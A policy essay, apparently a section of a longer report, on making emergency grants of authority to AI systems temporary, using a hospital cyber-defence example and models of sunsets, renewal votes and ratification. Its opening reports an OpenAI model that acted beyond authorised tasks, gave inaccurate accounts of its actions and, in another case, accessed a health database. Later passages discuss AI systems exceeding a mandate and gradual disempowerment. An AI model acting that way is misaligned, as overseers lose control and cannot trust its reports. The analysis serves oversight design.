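OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is relevant to limits on scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised actions.

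The decision to scrap the release was a success for testing, because the company found the fault before customers had the model. But the fault is a problem for a ministry that hopes to contain the system with a narrow order. In a cyberattack, the ministry would want a system that keeps trying when a task gets difficult, and in these tests that persistence made the system worse at staying within limits. Inaccurate reports would also undermine the ministry's trial, because the ministry would judge the system partly by the system's own record of its actions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November after spending nearly two months on stronger safeguards.

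OpenAI made these pauses because a monitor or a test had found a problem, not because an expiry date had arrived. It could wait because no hospital depended on the models. A ministry that finds the same problem in the second month of an attack may keep the system running anyway.

Stopping also did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic, a rival company. The knowledge that spread was useful and harmless, but leaked patient records would spread in the same way. Rai also mentions an experimental OpenAI model that had accessed an Australian health system database, and pausing a model does not reverse such an intrusion.

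### Adding residual harm to the ten-crisis example

Total exposure counts only months of delegation, so it leaves out residual harm. Let k be the residual harm of each grant, and m the ordinary harm of running the system for a month. Suppose, as before, that officials obtain two permanent grants of 60 months each, or six temporary grants that last 12 months on average because parliament renews them half the time. The totals are

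Two permanent grants: 120m + 2k

Six temporary grants: 72m + 6k

The temporary grants do more harm overall if starting a grant does more lasting damage than running the system for a year (4k > 48m, so k > 12m).

| Renewal probability | Harm from six temporary grants | Temporary grants do worse when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36m + 6k | k > 21m |
| 0.5 | 72m + 6k | k > 12m |
| 0.6 | 90m + 6k | k > 7.5m |
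| 0.7 | 120m + 6k | k > 0 |

Nobody has measured k or m for an AI system in a hospital. The residual harm would be large if most of the damage happened in the first nights, before anyone had tuned the system, or if each grant left dozens of suppliers with working credentials. It would be small if mistakes were rare, spread evenly over time and easy to reverse.

The comparison also leaves out the harm that the grants prevent. If each one prevents B units of harm by containing an attack, the four extra grants prevent 4B, and the sunset is better overall whenever B is greater than k − 12m. With k at 20 and m at 1, the temporary grants do 32 more units of harm than the permanent ones (192 against 160), but they are still better overall if each prevents more than 8 units. Someone who objects to the extra grants therefore needs to show that they do more harm than they prevent, not just that there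 are more of them.

### Safer cars and faster drivers

Economists have argued for fifty years over a similar pattern in road safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that American rules requiring safety equipment in cars had not reduced the death rate on the roads, because protected drivers took more risks and shifted some of the danger to pedestrians. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

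In the ten-crisis example, if the sunset shortened the grants without adding any, two 12-month grants would do 24m + 2k of harm, 96m less than the permanent ones. The four extra grants add 48m + 4k. With no residual harm, they cancel half of the safety gain. A full Peltzman effect, where they cancel all of it, requires k to reach 12m.

Later research on cars has mostly found smaller effects than Peltzman did. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws in American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. Other studies have found that drivers partly offset the safety gain by taking more risk. Together, this research suggests that people don't always cancel out a safety gain in this way.

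Risk compensation may be stronger among ministers than among drivers. A driver who speeds because he has a seat belt can still be hurt in a crash. A minister who approves another hospital grant because it lasts only six months mostly puts other people at risk, as Peltzman's drivers did to pedestrians. However, a parliament votes in public and can first take advice on the risks, which drivers rarely do.

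### Safeguards that make bad systems acceptable

Seat belts do protect drivers, but some critics of AI policy argue that certain safeguards offer little protection and mainly help institutions adopt systems they should have rejected.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to supervise algorithms in government. The policies all assume that people can do this effectively. Green argues that people often can't, so the requirement gives a "false sense of security" and makes faulty or controversial tools look legitimate. It also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the tools do harm. He would replace it with institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify using an algorithm at all before it adopts one.

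In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. They argue that the phrase implies a safety that the systems now in wide use don't have.

An expiry date could reassure people that humans are in control, much as a promise of human oversight does, and either safeguard can exist on paper while the practice differs. But Green examined the content of human-oversight policies and did not measure whether agencies with such policies adopted more algorithms than agencies without them. The experiments in which people accepted a flawed model once they could adjust its forecasts slightly are better evidence that a token safeguard increases use. An expiry date does have one advantage over human oversight, because a missed deadline is public, as the lapse of Section 702 showed,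 while a tired reviewer can approve everything without anyone noticing.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) goes further and argues that safeguards can speed up the transfer of power to AI. He imagines a future in which AI systems match or exceed people at most tasks and governments use them to allocate resources. Institutions set up registers where citizens can contest the systems' decisions. People see that their objections are recorded and apparently reviewed, but don't notice that the reviewers are also AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds. This gives the institution the legitimacy to delegate more, which Sahoo calls "legitimacy laundering". Renewal debates could have a similar effect if parliament held one every six months and never refused renewal.

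The paper's simulation does not support this part of the argument. It follows human capacity, C, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI systems recommend:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ·(1 − δ·Dₜ − α)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate, δ is the yearly loss of capacity from delegation, and α is a further loss in years when the remaining capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, and finds that capacity passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Registers and similar safeguards raise the average time to that point from 18 years to 25. In the simulation, then, the safeguards slow the decline, contrary to the legitimacy laundering argument that they would speed it up.

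Sahoo points out that the point of no return appears under slow, medium and fast rates of loss, after 8 to 50 years. But the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so any institution that keeps delegating must decline towards zero whatever rates he chooses. The result therefore follows from the form of the equation.

The paper's rates are assumptions with weak support. Its claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month rests partly on a 2009 article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As a historical check, the paper reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86 percent of the US federal budget, to $92 billion in 2024. The federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007, so the true share was closer to 5 percent.

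Taken at face value, Sahoo's rates favour short grants. A ministry that delegates everything and lets its engineers' skills go unused loses 17 percent of its capacity in a year, which is about 9 percent in six months and 61 percent in five years. A hospital network could recover from a six-month order that really ends, but it would lose more than a third of its capacity if parliament renewed the order for thirty months.

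### Temporary grants and permanent dependence

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* uses the Roman dictatorship to ask when a powerful agent gives its authority back. Its model case is Cincinnatus, who by tradition became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The paper argues that the office worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered politically if he had refused. When such conditions weaken, the rules for handing over power tend to be stronger than the rules for getting it back.

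In AI research, a system is corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, even where it has incentives to resist. Designers have to build into an AI system the restraint that Roman society supplied. The paper applies this to a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited mandate, which people may override and must reauthorise at regular intervals. The limits erode even with what amounts to a sunset clause. In a crisis the system acts beyond its mandate, and the legislature approves the action afterwards because it worked. Legislatures also hand over further tasks voluntarily, and the boundaries between tasks are already vague.

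The paper's most useful point for the hospital case is that several checks can depend on the same ability to judge whether the system did well. Parliament can refuse a renewal, courts can review the order and auditors can examine the logs, but if none of them can make that judgment, all the checks fail together, and adding an expiry date doesn't help. The hospital system is far from superintelligent, and engineers can usually establish the next morning whether a ward was infected. The checks should therefore work for now, as long as the ministry keeps some engineers who can do this.

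Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Changes in the economy, politics and culture can also reinforce each other. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and each step can look sensible at the time.

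An emergency order for hospital networks is a tiny part of such a process, and may not be part of it at all if it ends on time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegating authority does not by itself disempower people permanently, since they may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence is left.

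By that standard, the most important question is whether the country could still manage without the systems, and the number of delegations can affect whether each one is reversible. A hospital network that has lost its own engineers could borrow some from the railways or the power company for a few weeks while it hires replacements. But if the railways and the power company made the same six-month delegation in the same year and also moved their engineers to other work, there may be nobody to borrow. It would then be hard to end all the delegations in the same month, even if each would be easy to end on its own.

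## Ways to keep authority temporary without making it cheap

If several ministries can hand work to AI systems in the same year because each order looks short, one remedy is to put a burden on the officials who want the orders. The burden could apply when they issue an order, when they extend it, or when it does damage that outlasts it. The US Congress once wrote a burden of this kind into its emergency statutes. According to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, Congress wanted "persistent friction" after it had delegated a power, and relied partly on the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*.

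In the ten-crisis example, an added burden can lower the share of crises in which officials obtain a grant, the probability that a grant is renewed, or the harm each grant leaves behind, though few designs lower all three.

### The plain sunset

Kysar also argues that ordinary expiry dates, besides hiding budget costs, help legislators extract campaign contributions and other favours. A law with an expiry date lapses if Congress does nothing, so its beneficiaries have to keep paying to keep it alive. Lobbyists gain too, because clients rehire them for each renewal. When a staff member asked why Congress never made certain tax breaks permanent, one member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" The research tax credit had been renewed for nearly three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent, and Senate Republicans asked him for another extension instead.

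The company that supplies the hospital system would have a similar reason to lobby every six months, and probably more money for it than any patients' group. That would make renewal more likely. Kysar also thinks expiry dates disrupt planning. General Electric once warned investors that an expiring tax provision was a risk to its business. A supplier that may lose its hospital contract in six months likewise has little reason to spend money on rare faults.

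In a crisis, though, Kysar would relax her presumption against temporary laws. She thinks an expiry date then helps to build a coalition quickly, puts a check on hurried drafting, and restores the old rules automatically. But by making coalitions quicker to build, time limits could also lead to more grants of authority.

Governments often face little scrutiny when they renew emergency powers. Molloy reports in *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses* that in 2003 only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the debate on renewing Britain's power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister who had proposed the renewal. Thirteen MPs attended the first renewal debate on the control orders that replaced it. According to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, for more than 40 years the US Congress ignored its duty to consider, every six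 months, whether to end each national emergency.

When an emergency order expires, the statute that authorised it is still in force. In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) worry that agencies use old, broad grants of authority for purposes that the legislators who passed them never considered. They want Congress to reauthorise such statutes regularly, and to use sunsets or "hammer" provisions where legislators would otherwise not act. The health ministry's emergency statute may well predate AI agents. If it expired every few years, parliament would have to decide outside a crisis whether emergency orders may cover AI systems.

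### Expiry unless an evaluation supports renewal

A conditional sunset ends a grant of authority unless an evaluator finds that it has worked. In Underhill and Ayres's experiment, bills with this condition won about as much support as bills with an ordinary sunset, so it probably has little effect on the first vote. The condition is useful because it can end the authority of bad systems while letting good ones keep theirs.

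Suppose parliament renews 80 percent of hospital orders whatever the system's record, so each order lasts 30 months on average. Now suppose an independent evaluator must also approve each renewal, and she passes 90 percent of good systems and 20 percent of bad ones. A good system's chance of renewal falls to 72 percent, and its order lasts about 21 months on average. A bad system's chance falls to 16 percent, and its order lasts about seven months. If she can't tell the two apart and passes 90 percent of both, orders for bad systems also last about 21 months.

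The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which works with parliaments, concludes that sunset clauses protect democracy only when legislators draft them well and combine them with substantive reviews. France's camera experiment had a serious review, but its uncertain results led to an extension. A stricter rule would treat inconclusive results as a failure, which would give the ministry a reason to collect good evidence from the start.

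The ministry should not evaluate its own system, and the evaluator should not rely on the system's own account of what it did. Molloy asks whether independent experts or parliamentary committees should carry out these reviews, and how democratic expert review would be. One answer is to let the evaluator block a renewal but not grant one, so that parliament still has to vote.

### Rising majorities

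In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. A government could declare an emergency on its own for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue it for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 percent of the legislature, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

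Ackerman had mass detention after terrorist attacks in mind. He thought modern societies were too divided to sustain 80 percent support for long, so every emergency would be headed toward an end from the start. He also expected presidents to use their powers more gently if they foresaw later votes on renewing them. Renewal by simple majority doesn't provide the same assurance. Israel's parliament can renew its state of emergency each year by simple majority, and a Temple University law-journal post describes how those renewals became routine.

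The American rule, which Glass (2025) examines in *Partisan Emergencies*, puts the burden on the members who want to end an emergency. In the border wall dispute, majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate were not enough to end the emergency, according to the Cato Institute. Under Ackerman's rule, the president would have needed a majority in his favor within two weeks, but the 181 votes on his side were 42 percent of the House.

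Rising majority requirements could let a minority block a power the country still needs. In a chamber of 100, 41 members could stop an extension at the 60 percent stage and 21 could stop it at the 80 percent stage, perhaps to win an unrelated concession. The House voted by 55 percent to renew Section 702 in April 2026, and Canada's House of Commons confirmed the 2022 emergency by the same margin. Neither vote would have met the 60 percent threshold. Rising thresholds also restrain a government least when legislators are most frightened. The Patriot Act won 84 percent of the House vote, enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold.

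Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, worry that a formal emergency power is hard to leave unused. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would dare tell the victims' families that the attack was not an emergency. If they are right, Ackerman's scheme shortens each grant of power but increases the number of crises in which governments obtain one. They also point out that six months of emergency every five years would be a large share of the time. That share is a tenth, which is a lot for mass detention but less alarming for a system that isolates hospital wards.

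Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy. Ackerman fears politicians who exploit panic, yet politicians would have to adopt his scheme and then obey it. Kysar thinks it would help to pass the scheme in advance, when nobody knows whom it will favour, but she doubts that legislatures can manage so many votes. A government can also get around such a scheme more simply, by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires 60 percent of the National Assembly to approve any extension of a state of emergency after the first. During the pandemic, the government instead used an ordinary disaster statute, and a minister extended the "state of disaster" month by month for two years. That may have been the right law for an epidemic, but it also let the government avoid those votes.

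### A ceiling on months

Scotland's first coronavirus law of 2020 had a simpler limit. Most of it was due to expire after six months, and the Scottish Parliament could extend it at most twice, by six months each time. Molloy called the resulting 18 months "the absolute limit", but legislators can replace a statutory limit by passing a new law, and in June 2021 the Parliament passed another Act that kept many of the provisions until March 2022.

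If an 18-month ceiling did hold, the hospital order would last 14.6 months on average at a renewal probability of 0.8. The table compares this with the other designs, using the same six grants and six-month terms. The figure for rising majorities assumes the first renewal succeeds 80 percent of the time, the second 50 percent and each later one 20 percent. The figure for the conditional sunset assumes half the systems are bad.

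| Design | Average months per grant | Total for six grants | Number of grants at which the total passes 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sunset | 30 | 180 | 5 |
| Conditional sunset | 14.3 | 86 | 9 |
| Rising majorities | 13.8 | 83 | 9 |
| 18-month ceiling | 14.6 | 88 | 9 |

The last three rows are close together only because of the invented figures. With any of those designs, though, total exposure from six grants stays well below the 120 months from the two permanent ones. But opponents may be more willing to agree to a grant if they can trust its limit. If officials obtained a grant in nine crises out of ten, total exposure would be back above 120 months, and each of the nine grants would leave some residual harm.

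Parliament could cap the total time across all grants. The ministry might have 60 months of emergency AI authority to use over a decade. Any month used on a mild attack would be unavailable for a severe one, so the ministry would have its own reason to switch the system off when an attack ended. But a minister who uses the months freely may have left office before they run out. If her successor faces the worst attack of the decade with no months left, parliament will almost certainly vote for more.

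### A higher bar at the start

The proposals in Kevin Frazier's October 2026 article for the Cato Institute would make emergency powers harder to grant as well as to renew. A governor could use them in an AI crisis only after objective, verifiable findings, which might come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or an AI company's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated statutes.

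An objective trigger should reduce the share of crises in which officials obtain a grant of authority. It also gives politicians something to tell the families in Tribe and Gudridge's example. Limits on scope reduce residual harm, because an order that lets the hospital system isolate networks but not delete files leaves less to repair.

Tribe and Gudridge think that counterterrorism may need "narrow but constant power" more than broad, temporary powers. Similarly, an ordinary law could let hospital software quarantine a single computer at any hour, under routine supervision. The ministry would then need an emergency order only to quarantine a whole ward's computers, and might ask for fewer orders.

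Some American states limited their governors' emergency powers after the pandemic. Frazier reports that Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and that legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also enacted limits. Michigan's Supreme Court had already struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Frazier considers these reforms reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

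It is unclear whether the limits changed the number of declarations. Frazier gives no figures, and a comparison with 2020 would mean little, since every state declared an emergency that year. Pennsylvania's governor can still declare an emergency alone, so the 21-day rule should affect how long emergencies last more than how many are declared. Governor Tom Wolf declared an emergency over opioid deaths in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days for more than three years. Once he needed the legislature's consent, its leaders declined to extend the emergency, and it ended in August 2021.

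Results were more mixed in other states. In September 2021 Kentucky's legislature extended the governor's Covid-19 emergency but ended the statewide mask rule for schools. In Michigan, the health department reissued many of the restrictions under a public health statute within days of the court's ruling.

### Act first, then seek approval by name

A hybrid design would keep the personal accountability of Gross's model without the illegality. A statute would let a named minister switch the system on immediately but require her to ask parliament within 14 days to ratify the decision. If parliament refused or did not vote, the system would stop and an inquiry would follow. The ministry would have to use its own budget to compensate anyone the system had harmed, much as Ackerman proposes compensating innocent people caught up in mass detention. Because the minister would be acting lawfully, engineers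 could obey her, and an AI system designed to refuse illegal orders would start.

The earlier formula for the cost of breaking the law also works here, with smaller numbers. If preparing for the vote costs the minister 30 units and a refusal another 100, her expected cost is

30 + (1 − p)·100

The hybrid takes 40 units from her when her case is strong and p is 0.9, and 80 when her case is weak and p is 0.5. The ordinary six-month order took 60 units in both cases, so the hybrid takes fewer units when p is above 0.7 and more when p is below it. The hybrid should discourage weak requests more than strong ones, which none of the limits on renewal does.

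Fewer requests also mean less residual harm. If the hybrid cut the number of grants from six to four, and a conditional sunset kept each to 14.3 months, total exposure would be 57 months. These four grants would do more harm than two permanent ones only if the residual harm from each grant equaled more than about 31 months of ordinary harm. With six grants of the same length, the threshold is about nine months.

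The design fails when parliament will ratify anything, because p is then close to 1 and the minister loses only about 30 units, half as much as for an ordinary order. A partial remedy could come from Canada's Emergencies Act, which requires an inquiry that reports after the fear has faded. Parliament could vote again on the minister's conduct after receiving the report, before compensation is settled.

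### Both designs in a real attack

The conditional sunset and the ratification hybrid look like the best two options. The hybrid discourages weak requests, the conditional sunset shortens orders for systems that work badly, and neither lets a fifth of parliament switch off a system that works.

For the conditional sunset, the evaluator would need to know how often the system disconnected a healthy ward. She could pick 400 disconnections at random and have an engineer check each one the next morning. If the system was wrong one time in ten, the sample would give the error rate to within about three percentage points. At half an hour each, the checks would take 200 hours, or a week's work for five engineers, which is manageable even during an attack.

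Finding out how many infections the system prevented would be much harder, because it requires a comparison with hospitals that don't use it. The ministry could leave one hospital in twenty under manual control, which would also keep some engineers in practice. But patients in those hospitals would bear the risk, since the malware spreads faster than engineers can decide how to respond. Many doctors would refuse to take part. Without the comparison, the evaluator might have to answer "we don't know" in month six, and the order would lapse. If the attackers returned in month seven, the hospitals would not have the system until the ministry obtained a new grant of authority.

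The hybrid would let the ministry restart the system that night, but it has drawbacks. A minister who fears a refusal may hesitate. An engineer working alone could decide on three wards in an hour. The ministry would also have to pull people away from the response to prepare its report. As under Gross's model, parliament would face far too many disconnections to judge one by one.

The worst case is that parliament refuses approval while the malware is still spreading. The statute would need to require a handover period of a few days and enough engineers on call to take the work back. The ministry would have to pay those engineers throughout the grant, even if parliament approved everything. This is the most useful cost in either design because it makes it possible to switch the system off.

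Nobody has tested these designs on an AI system that acts without approval, and even for ordinary emergency powers the evidence comes from only a handful of cases. A ministry could test parts of the designs before an attack. Hospitals that already let security software disconnect infected computers could give an outside evaluator 400 past disconnections to check, and legislators could rehearse a ratification vote using the evaluator's findings.
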